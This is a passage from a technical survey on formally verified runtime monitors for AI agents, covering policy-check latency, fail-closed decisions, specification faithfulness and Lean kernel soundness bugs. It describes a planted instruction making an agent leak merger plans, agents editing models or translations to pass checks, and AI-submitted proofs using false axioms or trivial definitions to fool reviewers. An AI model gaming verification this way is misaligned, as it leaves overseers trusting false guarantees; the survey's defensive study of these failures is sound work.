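The kernel can only check a proof that already exists. Rashie's design generates proofs in the configuration phase, but a statement about a trade of 50,000 Apple shares against this afternoon's capital is new, so a program has to construct its proof while the agent runs. Rashie suggests `grind`, one of Lean's tactics for automatic reasoning. The tactic has to search for a proof, so its running time varies, and it can fail on a true statement. LEANGUARD's search for repairs constructs a proof for each call it suggests. That search took a median of 2 milliseconds,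 400 times as long as Cedar's evaluation.

A failed search is also less informative than a failed check. A compiled check returns false only if the trade is over the limit, but a tactic can also fail because it stopped before finding a proof. Blocking the trade is right either way. However, Rashie's protocol records the action as refuted and has a language model turn the failed proof into an explanation for customers and auditors, which could then name a rule that the trade didn't break.

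The assurance also differs. A compiled check relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, while a proof for each action would not require trusting the compiler's translation of the policy. Rashie's description combines the speed of the compiled check with the assurance of the proof. A bank would do better to prove once, for every trade and every amount of capital, that a function accepts only trades within 10% of the capital. It could then run the compiled function on each trade, realistically in a few microseconds.

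### Measured overheads

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the most detailed timings. Its monitor, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which. FORGE enforces policies written in Datalog, a rule language developed for databases. One rule blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends, directly or indirectly, on both untrusted text and secret data.

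*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a simpler rule language. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions written as Python functions, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user.

| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, Lean model | Evaluating one test input | 0.005 ms (average) |
| Cedar, Rust engine | Evaluating one test input | 0.007 ms (average) |
| FORGE, at the monitor | Evaluating the policy, waiting for current events, queueing | 0.19 ms (median, 32 agents at once) |
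| FORGE, at the agent | The same, plus communication and overhead in the agent's Python code | 0.72 ms (median, 32 agents at once) |
| AgentSpec, code agents | Evaluating conditions after a trigger | 2.83 ms (average) |
| AgentSpec, household robots | Evaluating conditions after a trigger | 1.11 ms (average) |

The table has no row for Progent because its evaluation covers attacks and approvals, not time per call. Matching a call against Progent's rules should be quick, but keeping the rules up to date is probably much slower, since a language model has to check after each tool call whether they need changing.

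These times are hard to compare because each covers different work. AgentSpec's figures exclude the response, which may involve waiting for a person or another call to a language model. They also exclude the 1.42 milliseconds it takes to parse a rule. Even so, a hundred evaluations would add only about 0.3 seconds to a code agent's average run of 25.4 seconds. FORGE processed about 24,000 decisions a second in a separate test, but that test replayed recorded requests against a fixed graph, without adding new events.

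Whole tasks slow down mainly because of refusals. The policy check itself takes less than a millisecond, but after a refusal the agent has to call its language model again to decide what to do next. In τ²-bench, the average airline task took 70.7 seconds with FORGE and 67.1 without it, while retail tasks took about the same time with or without it. In another experiment, a planted instruction told an agent to email secret merger plans to an attacker, and the agent without FORGE did so in all five trials. Across these attacks and some harmless tasks, the average time rose from 5.3 seconds without FORGE to 11.1 seconds with the rule about untrusted text and secret data.

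### Reaching a verdict in time

An SMT solver may answer one query in a millisecond and run for minutes on another that looks much the same. A monitor that calls a solver therefore needs a time limit, and it must refuse the action when the limit expires. If it let the action through, an attacker could get past it with a complicated enough request. The limit should cover the whole decision, including fetching facts, because a database that doesn't respond can hold up the agent as long as a solver can.

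The monitor should treat "unknown" as a refusal too, but record the reason, because a timeout, a missing fact and a broken rule need different responses. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, but not when the payment is over the limit.

Restricting the policy language makes such failures rarer. For linear arithmetic without quantifiers, a solver can always reach an answer given enough time and memory. Datalog has a stronger guarantee, since evaluating a fixed policy always ends with a definite result, in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. That guarantee can't cover the outside functions, including classifiers, that FORGE also lets policies call.

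A definite result can still be wrong if a fact is missing, because Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. If FORGE fails to record that an email depends on an untrusted document, the rule against sending it doesn't apply. The email is then sent if another rule permits it or if the monitor allows actions by default. Refusing actions by default, as LEANGUARD does, prevents the second case.

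Caching verdicts saves time but can break the spending limit. Suppose the monitor stores the verdict "pay(40) is allowed" when s = 60 and reuses it for the next identical request. The two payments then bring the total to 140. A stored verdict is valid only for the same action, arguments, policy and facts, so the cache key must include all four. Every payment changes s, so caching payment verdicts saves little time. Caching is more useful for compiled policies, for proofs that hold for all inputs, and for repeated requests to read the same unchanged file.

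Facts can also change when there is no cache. FORGE numbers its events, and each request carries the event number that the policy engine must reach before deciding. This prevents decisions based on an outdated graph, as long as FORGE registers each event before anything else can use it. Palumbo and colleagues note that a tool that starts several tasks internally may violate this assumption.

But the facts can change again between the decision and the payment, for example when two agents share a budget. So the monitor should record which version of the total it used. It then uses one indivisible step to check that this version is still current and reserve the money. If the version has changed, the monitor must decide again using the new total.

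### A latency budget for one payment

Suppose an agent proposes pay(40) when s = 60. The time for the compiled check below comes from Cedar, and the other times are assumptions for a system with a nearby database.

| Step | Compiled check | Solver query |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the tool call | 2,000 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Parse the call | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Read s and its version | 5 ms | 5 ms |
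| Decide | 0.005 ms | 20 ms |
| Confirm the version and reserve 40 | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| The bank makes the payment | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Record the outcome | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Total | about 2,215 ms | about 2,235 ms |

The solver adds less than 1% to the total time. If another agent changes the spending total in the meantime, the monitor has to reread it, decide again and retry the reservation, which adds about 10 milliseconds with the compiled check.

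A needless refusal causes a much longer delay. If the solver reaches a 50-millisecond limit, the agent has to call its model again, which takes another 2 seconds. If this happens with one legitimate payment in a hundred, the extra model calls add an average of 20 milliseconds per payment, as much as the solver's normal queries. It is therefore worth basing the time limit on the slowest legitimate requests instead of the median.

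A company that makes thousands of payments a second could not reserve each one in a database against a single shared limit. Those reservations have to happen one at a time, so at 5 milliseconds each, the database can complete only 200 a second, however fast the check is. The company would have to keep the total in memory or give each agent its own share of the limit.

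## Testing whether the specification says what was meant

A monitor can return answers in microseconds, each backed by a proof, and still enforce the wrong rule. A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and assumptions, but it cannot show that those definitions match the running code or that the theorem matches what the company wanted.

The payments example can go wrong in both ways. A model that merges the check and the payment into one step hides the race between two agents. A specification that limits spending per session may match the code even though the company wanted a daily limit.

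### The dispute over 16 bug fixes

A public argument about these gaps began in late September 2026. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, reported in a post that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. He said a couple of short prompts had led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026) report in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* that the post had about a million views.

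Some readers concluded that verification now takes only a prompt, and others objected that nobody knew what the proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) replied in *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company. They accept that the bugs are real and recommend the method for finding more, but they argue that such a run does not prove the code correct. When Claude reads TypeScript and writes Lean, the Lean version is Claude's interpretation of the program. It may leave out an error path, and no proof about the Lean version will reveal the omission.

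Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator based on a defined meaning of the source language. Such a translator can also contain bugs, but correcting one rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it. For a concurrent protocol, they accept that a deliberately simplified model may be better, provided somebody also argues that it covers the program's relevant behaviour. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) points out that people must come up with a property before they can verify it, and that TLA+ cannot express some properties at all.

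Distinguishing bug-finding from proof resolves much of the disagreement. A false alarm from an inaccurate model does little harm because a developer can try to reproduce the bug in the real program, but a clean result leaves the developer with nothing to reproduce. Cherny's 16 fixes are therefore good evidence that the method finds bugs, but they don't show how many bugs remain.

### Does the model match the code?

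Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, measure how well language models write TLA+ models of real software. The benchmark has eleven systems, from a lock with 213 lines of Rust to ZooKeeper's leader election with 5,360 lines of Java. It scores each TLA+ model on four things:

- **Syntax:** whether it is valid TLA+.
- **Runtime:** how much of it TLC can execute without errors.
- **Conformance:** whether it matches the behaviour of the real program.
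- **Invariants:** how many of the system's known invariants hold in it.

The researchers measure conformance by adding logging to the real program and running it. TLC then checks whether each log matches a path through the model. If TLC cannot match a step, the model and the code differ at that step.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes a case in which Claude was asked to specify etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent across servers. The result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and had little to do with etcd. On the benchmark, the leading language models scored near 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.

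Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper contained two typical errors. When a real ZooKeeper server receives a new vote from a peer, it overwrites the peer's old vote, but the model kept both. The model also ignored any message from a later election round, whereas a real server advances its own round number and then processes the message. Real servers do this in every election, so the model left out states that the real system always reaches.

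For a safety proof, leaving real behaviour out of the model is more dangerous than including impossible states, which cause at most a false alarm. A missing state can hide a real violation, as with the late bank payment left out of the reservation model.

The benchmark's average may not carry over to other kinds of software. *SysMoBench* (2026), a blog review of the original paper, criticizes the benchmark because most of its distributed systems are variants of consensus protocols. These have well-known published specifications, so a model is probably more likely to recite a specification for them than for a company's own payment service.

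Newer agents do better. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on five other systems. It reached 70% conformance as a plain coding agent, 75% with the standard TLA+ tools, and 100% with Specula, which makes agents compare their TLA+ model with real logs and repair it until the two agree.

A model that reproduces recorded runs can still be wrong, because an agent can change the model just to fit them. In one case, the agent was modelling a server that copies log entries from a leader. To make the recorded runs replay, it let the server always overwrite the end of its log. A delayed message could then erase a committed entry, which the real code prevents. Specula caught the bad repair by also checking the model against the invariant that any two servers agree on their committed entries.

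Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, of which 207 were new. Its first attempts were often wrong, and the agents had to repair the TLA+ model for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36. One invariant, which stated that a network link's two gateways are never both on standby, took four revisions because each counterexample turned out to show legitimate behavior, such as a handover between gateways. An invariant inferred from code is a guess about what the developers intended. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not formally guarantee that the model or its invariants are complete.

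### Does the specification match the intention?

A theorem can be true and useless. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave language models deliberately false steps of mathematical reasoning to translate into Lean. One step claimed that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. Kimina, a model trained for such translations, produced this statement:

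```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption `h` can never hold. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof of the false claim. When the researchers gave Kimina the same step with the correct value, it made x a real number.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. To measure it, they took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a language model alter each one to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute every translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly changed the meaning.

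All four specialised translators silently corrected many false steps. Goedel, the best at translating correct steps, also corrected false ones most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, corrected false steps much less often. The test gives only a lower bound on errors, because a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

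In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 whole statements from university textbooks into Lean, with access to Lean's error messages and a search tool. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. (Tolmach and Klaus cite an earlier version of the paper, with 89.5% and 60.5%.) Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed with the judges, and a majority of them confirmed real errors in 54.

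One error arose because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Under that definition, a set containing only the zero matrix meets the assumptions of the Lean version but does not contain the identity.

Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more faithful translations, but also more unfaithful ones that compiled. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent this feedback and no other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. Of these, the number judged faithful rose from 45 to 127, and the number judged unfaithful rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps editing a translation until it compiles may change the meaning of the statement.

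Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, do far better. Each had 83.3% of its translations accepted, without tools and in one attempt. GPT-5.2, the only judge for these runs, rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a closer review by two newer models classified only four as translation errors. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. The real error rate could be higher, since nobody reviewed the accepted translations and Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work. Even so, an older judge model is a poor way to find a newer translator's errors.

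The program specifications in *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) are much closer to rules about actions than textbook theorems are. Agents wrote preconditions and postconditions for 581 programming-competition problems in the Rust verifier Verus. The researchers made these specifications executable and ran them on the official competition tests and on inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed all the tests on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 51.1% to 57.8% for other leading models and 21.5% to 25.5% for open-source models. Agents often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program.

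Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible errors with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. A postcondition that accepts any position holding the number is too weak, because a program that returns the third copy would pass verification. A precondition that requires every number in the list to be different is too strict, because the proof then doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers, and the program can do anything when given one.

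A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Business rules appear no easier to formalize, since Winston and colleagues' airline policy became usable only after a person edited the fourth translation.

### Deriving the specification from the user's instruction

A company can review a spending limit for weeks. An instruction such as "update the database, but don't delete anything without asking me" applies to one task, and the agent starts work immediately. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives a specification from such an instruction.

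A language model first translates the instruction into a single goal with parameters and constraints, written in the logic programming language Prolog. A model then divides the goal into tool calls and gives each one a precondition and a postcondition. It also lists risky patterns, such as the database command `DROP`, which deletes a table. During the task, a Prolog program checks that each proposed call contains no risky pattern and that earlier steps have established its precondition. The program then approves the call, requires the user's confirmation, sends the call back for revision or rejects the task.

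Batole and colleagues tested this on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark that simulates an agent's tools. The share of tasks with a failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average quality of task completion rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a 0-to-3 scale. Agents corrected themselves after 68% of blocked actions.

A failure rate of 39% is still high, and the design has weak points. A Prolog interpreter checks the syntax of the derived specification, but nothing checks its meaning. If the language model leaves "without asking me" out of the specification, the monitor will not enforce it. A list of patterns that contains `DROP` but not `DELETE` would let an agent empty a table row by row. The monitor also records a step's postcondition as met once it approves the step, so a failed backup could still count as done.

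Derived rules are safest when added to fixed ones. If a user writes "pay the caterer no more than 30", the derived rule x ≤ 30 can apply alongside the company's limit, s + x ≤ 100. A mistranslation may then allow a payment of 40 that the user didn't want, but it cannot allow one that breaks the company's limit.

### Six tests for the payments monitor

The following tests go roughly from cheap to expensive. Each example contains a mistake planted to show what the test can catch.

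1. **Check that the assumptions can be satisfied.** Suppose a theorem about payments should assume s ≤ 100, but its author types s > 100. Together with x > 0 and s + x ≤ 100, this can never hold. A solver will therefore prove any conclusion, even that the total never exceeds 5. Running the solver on the assumptions alone reveals the mistake, because it returns unsat. With the correct assumption, it returns values such as s = 60 and x = 40.

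2. **Exhibit an allowed and a refused action for each rule.** Suppose the author writes s + x < 100 instead of s + x ≤ 100. Every proof still succeeds, because a stricter check also protects the limit. At s = 60, however, the monitor should allow pay(40) and refuse pay(41), and this one refuses both. The test must also confirm that the specification accepts the starting state. Otherwise, a specification that wrongly excludes s = 60 would appear to handle pay(41) correctly. *VerusEval* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written Verus specifications, includes this safeguard.

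3. **Break the specification on purpose and see whether a proof fails.** Suppose the conclusion of the Lean theorem `step_keeps_limit` mentions the old state by mistake instead of the new one, so that the theorem only repeats its assumption. The first two tests find nothing, because the assumption is satisfiable and the monitor itself works. But if somebody deletes the spending check from `step`, the proof still succeeds, so it never depended on that check. A surviving proof needs investigation, though it isn't always a mistake. Deleting x > 0 from the reservation rule leaves the correct version of this theorem provable too, because that condition protects r ≥ 0 instead.

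4. **Replay real logs.** Suppose the model adds x to the total for each payment, but the bank also charges a fee of 1. A log shows a total of 60, a payment of 30 and then a total of 91, where the model allows only 90. Cutting logs into single steps, as the SysMoBench team now does, shows which action is wrong. The right repair includes the fee in both the effect and the precondition, which becomes s + x + 1 ≤ 100. A special case for payments of 30 would also make this log replay, so the repaired model should face logs that played no part in the repair. Logs cannot test an action that nobody has recorded, so it is worth provoking timeouts and failed payments deliberately.

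5. **Compare the model and the code on random inputs.** Suppose the production code drops decimals before the check but sends the original amount to the bank. At s = 60, a request for 40.9 passes as 40, and the total reaches 100.9. The model refuses the request because it accepts only whole numbers. If every past invoice was for a whole number of units, the logs contain no trace of this. Random inputs will expose the difference if they include decimals, along with negative amounts, enormous amounts and malformed text. This is the differential testing that Cedar's developers use, and Tolmach and Klaus recommend it as a lighter alternative to proving a translation correct.

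6. **Have someone other than the author review the statements.** Suppose the code, the model and the theorem all give each agent its own limit of 100, but the company meant one limit for all agents together. If the same person also wrote the test cases, every earlier test can pass. The reviewer can skip the proofs, which Lean checks, but must read the theorem and every definition it uses.

The reviewer should write down whether some example actions ought to be allowed before reading the formal version. If agent A has spent 60 and agent B asks for 70, the company would want the payment refused, but this specification allows it. The information barrier in the PocketFlow project had a similar purpose, since it kept the author of the safety property from copying the code's assumptions.

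A language model is useful as an extra reviewer, but it shouldn't be the only one, since the judge missed 26% of failures. People are unreliable graders too. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' human reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time on 69 disputed translations. Concrete cases are easier to settle than the general question of whether a formula is faithful. If two reviewers expect different verdicts on agent B's request, the English rule is ambiguous, and whoever is responsible for the budget has to decide what it means.

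## Testing whether the proof checker can be trusted

A reviewer who reads only the theorem and its definitions relies on Lean to check the proof correctly. But in 2026 people found several ways to make Lean accept proofs of false statements.

### What a checked result rests on

When a tactic such as `omega` succeeds, it produces a proof term, a complete record of the argument in the kernel's small language. The kernel checks this record step by step. The guide to Lean's kernel by ammkrn, in *Trust*, lists what the user must still trust. Lean's logic must be consistent, the kernel must implement it correctly, and the operating system and hardware must run the kernel faithfully. Any axioms the proof adds must also be true. Running a compiled Lean program also requires trusting the compiler and the runtime.

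A soundness bug is a mistake that lets the kernel accept a wrong proof. Such a bug usually makes it possible to prove False, and every other statement follows from False, including the statement that a monitor with no spending check keeps to the spending limit.

Rocq has the same design and has also had soundness bugs. Carneiro (2024) recalls in *Lean4Lean* that these bugs were one reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. The developers extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly to make it faster, and the new features introduced some bugs.

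An SMT solver usually provides less evidence for its answers. When Z3 returns sat, anyone can confirm the answer by putting its values into the formula, but an unsat answer normally comes with nothing to inspect. The user then has to trust the whole solver, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Query B allows a payment only if the solver returns unsat, so every payment it allows depends on an answer that is hard to recheck.

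Some solvers can also produce a certificate, a list of inference steps that a much smaller program can verify. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, which proves statements about fixed-width numbers such as 64-bit totals, uses an outside solver to find a certificate and a checker proved correct in Lean to verify it.

A developer can replay a counterexample from TLC by hand, but the only evidence for a report of "no violation" is the search itself. To save memory, TLC stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state. If two states have the same fingerprint, TLC skips one of them, along with any states reachable only through it. TLC prints an estimate of the probability of such a collision, which is usually tiny.

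| Result | What others can recheck | What must be right without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean or Rocq proof | The proof term, with a different kernel | The logic, the axioms and the kernel |
| SMT solver returns unsat, no certificate | Nothing, except by solving again | The whole solver |
| SMT solver returns unsat, with certificate | The certificate | The certificate checker and the step that turned the question into formulas |
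| TLC finds no violation | Nothing, except by searching again | TLC, its fingerprints and the Java system it runs on |

### The kernel bugs of 2026

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get an invalid proof accepted.

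Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

The disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but it didn't detect a wrong type name in another kind of expression. Kumar's file put an expression of that kind in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes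 the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. Carneiro's lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug because Carneiro had ported that part from the official kernel. A second implementation offers little protection against bugs in code ported from the first.

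The developers then looked for more bugs with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity that found further mistakes in the kernel. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), published on 10 August, list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Of these, only the Collatz bug and one other could get a false proof past comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, when the user ran it without an independent kernel.

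These bugs matter more than they used to because AI models have become very good at finding them, according to Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at Lean FRO. Some people wondered whether an agent asked for a difficult proof might look for a kernel bug instead. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports that he has seen no agent try this without being explicitly asked, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. Agents have easier ways to cheat, such as the false assumption and the fake proof checker in the TLAPS benchmark.

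### Kernels with proofs of their own

In October, Lean began shipping with four more kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check` exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox with the official kernel. With `--paranoid`, it also runs the other four, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

Con-leche is the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Breitner first tried a checker that used set theory to justify each step of every proof it checked. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche instead has a single proof that covers every input. Claude models wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

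The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each term of that type as a member of the set. A statement is a type in Lean, and its proofs are the terms of that type. False is interpreted as the empty set, which has no members, so a proof of False can't have an interpretation. Proving that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation therefore shows that con-leche never accepts a proof of False.

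This argument assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the usual set theory, is consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", extremely large infinite sizes. A contradiction in this set theory would be much more serious than a bug in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) presents translations between Lean's logic and set theory as reassurance for mathematicians who are used to sets.

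The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have hidden a flaw. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche depends on. If Lean's library for large numbers multiplied two particular numbers wrongly, con-leche might accept a false equation even though its algorithm is correct.

Breitner made con-ron to guard against bugs in Lean's compiler and runtime. An AI translated con-leche into Rust, and Breitner used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation refines con-leche's checking algorithm. The Rust compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so a false proof that got past con-leche because of such a bug would probably fail in con-ron. The two kernels would still share any mistake in what Breitner set out to prove about con-leche, so nanoda remains useful.

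The added assurance takes little computation. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche. De Moura warns that the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. A spending monitor will never come near that size.

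### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checking is worthwhile. In Isabelle, a theorem is a value of a protected type, and only the kernel's inference rules can create such values. Isabelle can therefore discard each step after carrying it out. Lean and Rocq store the whole proof, which takes a lot of memory, but their defenders point out that other programs can then recheck it. When Paulson wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, had just missed one too.

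Paulson also thinks kernels such as Lean's contain too much. Isabelle's developers derive data types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles data types directly, and the Collatz bug was in that code. Paulson recommends HOL Light, which has a very small kernel, or Candle, a verified version of it.

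De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains a partial answer. Kumar needed two different bugs to get past two kernels, and nanoda caught all the mistakes that the OpenAI system found. Paulson could maintain that the record is still empty, because people went looking for these bugs and nanoda did not stop a false proof in ordinary use. But an attacker who had found one of the bugs first would have failed against nanoda, which matters more for a security check.

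De Moura also argues that the kernel must be able to check a proof in a separate process, without trusting the program that produced it, because an attacker can write Lean's compiled proof files directly or alter Lean's memory. Storing the proof makes this separate check possible.

Breitner writes that using several checkers worked well for years, but considers verified checkers the real remedy. Breitner's work also gives some support to Paulson's view on the size of kernels. While developing the abandoned checker, Breitner wrote a tool that builds every kind of Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves as it should. Lean's developers are now also simplifying the kernel's logic.

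### Judging a claim that something is "verified in Lean"

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. In response, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, lists four questions to ask about any such code. The questions apply equally well to a monitor. Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, so the example here is a proof submitted by an AI agent. The theorem is `run_keeps_limit`, which states that no sequence of actions takes spending and reservations above 100.

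1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in English? This is the problem of the previous section, and no kernel can solve it. For about 38 of OpenAI's papers, the accompanying Lean code didn't even state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

2. Does the code compile? The reviewer should compile it in a sandbox, because Lean code can run programs and delete files while it compiles. The submission should also name its Lean version. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI models put the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the newest release, and only one of the 25 sets of instructions specified a version.

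3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? An agent may have left a gap or assumed what it couldn't prove.

4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? Running `lake check --paranoid` with current versions of all the kernels is the best available test.

The third question needs the most explanation. The reviewer can begin by adding one line after the theorem:

```lean
#print axioms run_keeps_limit
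```

Lean then lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three are standard: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, some part of the proof is unfinished. Any other name means an added assumption, which might look like this:

```lean
axiom fits (s x : Int) : s + x ≤ 100
```

With s = 100 and x = 1, this axiom implies that 101 is at most 100. This contradicts arithmetic, but Lean will accept any theorem that uses the axiom. Searching the submitted file for the words `sorry` and `axiom` is a useful first step, but it misses anything in an imported library.

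The reviewer has to run the command for each theorem separately. `lake check` also lists axioms, but for everything it exported, including Lean's own basic library. Artificial Wasteland tried it on a theorem that uses no axioms, and the list still included all three standard ones.

A malicious file can even change how Lean interprets the statement. To protect against this, Comparator has the reviewer write the statement in a separate, trusted file. It builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the submission's statement matches the trusted one and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then replays the proof through one or more kernels.

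The trusted file should contain the definition of `step` as well as the theorem. If the submission supplies a definition instead, Lean's comparator checks its name and type but accepts any value. The comparator's documentation gives the example of a number that only has to be larger than 37. An agent could therefore submit a `step` that refuses every action, which makes the theorem trivially true.

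All the kernels accepted Artificial Wasteland's 26 files after the two broken ones were repaired. But 13 statements on the site overstated what the files proved, so checking the first question revealed far more problems than checking the fourth.

### The compiled monitor

These checks establish that the theorem about `step` is true, but the deployed monitor is a compiled program, which no kernel checks. Its trusted base includes the compiler and the faster, hand-written versions of some library functions that Lean substitutes in compiled programs. Each version must behave exactly like the definition used in the proofs. Even `s + x` depends on one, because compiled programs use a separate library for arithmetic on large integers.

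Trail of Bits, a security company, found a function whose compiled replacement behaved differently from its logical definition (Ilunga, 2026, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*). The function extracts part of a text. For an extremely large starting position, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. The `native_decide` tactic lets a proof use the results of compiled code, so Trail of Bits could prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, then derive Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. The kernel had no bug, and `#print axioms` reveals an extra axiom in the bogus proof.

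A monitor could have had the same fault without any such warning. Suppose a payment request gives the position of the recipient's name within a longer text, and the monitor refuses the request if the name is empty. Its developers prove that an out-of-range position always leads to a refusal. But when the compiled monitor receives such a position, it takes the whole text as the name and goes on to its next check. The theorem is true, needs no extra axiom and passes every kernel, because the fault exists only in the running program.

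Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's decision procedure short and using numbers instead of text wherever possible. They can also use differential testing to compare the compiled program with the kernel's evaluation of `step`, including on extreme inputs. Translating the monitor to Rust and proving the translation correct, as Breitner did for con-ron, gives them a second program to compare it with. A machine-code proof like the one for xv6 would reduce the risk even more.

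Kernel bugs are less dangerous to a monitor like this, because nobody can send the kernel a proof while the agent is running. A monitor that accepts proofs from the agent, as in proof-carrying code, is much more exposed, because one soundness bug would let an attacker "prove" that a payment of a million is within the limit. Such a monitor should reject submissions that define new data types, because the Collatz exploit needed to define them. It should also refuse the payment unless at least two independent kernels accept the proof.

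## Proving properties of a neural network itself

The proofs about monitors hold whatever the model proposes, so they are no evidence that its proposals will be sensible. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so proving properties of the network itself is also possible in principle. Researchers have done this mostly for networks that classify images or control machines.

### From a network to a formula

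A network computes in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. In many networks this function is the ReLU:

relu(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit passes its input on unchanged if the input is positive, when the unit is called active, and outputs 0 if the input is negative, when it is called inactive. Training has fixed the weights, so once we know which units are active, the network's output is a linear formula in its inputs.

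The following network has one input, two ReLU units and one output:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

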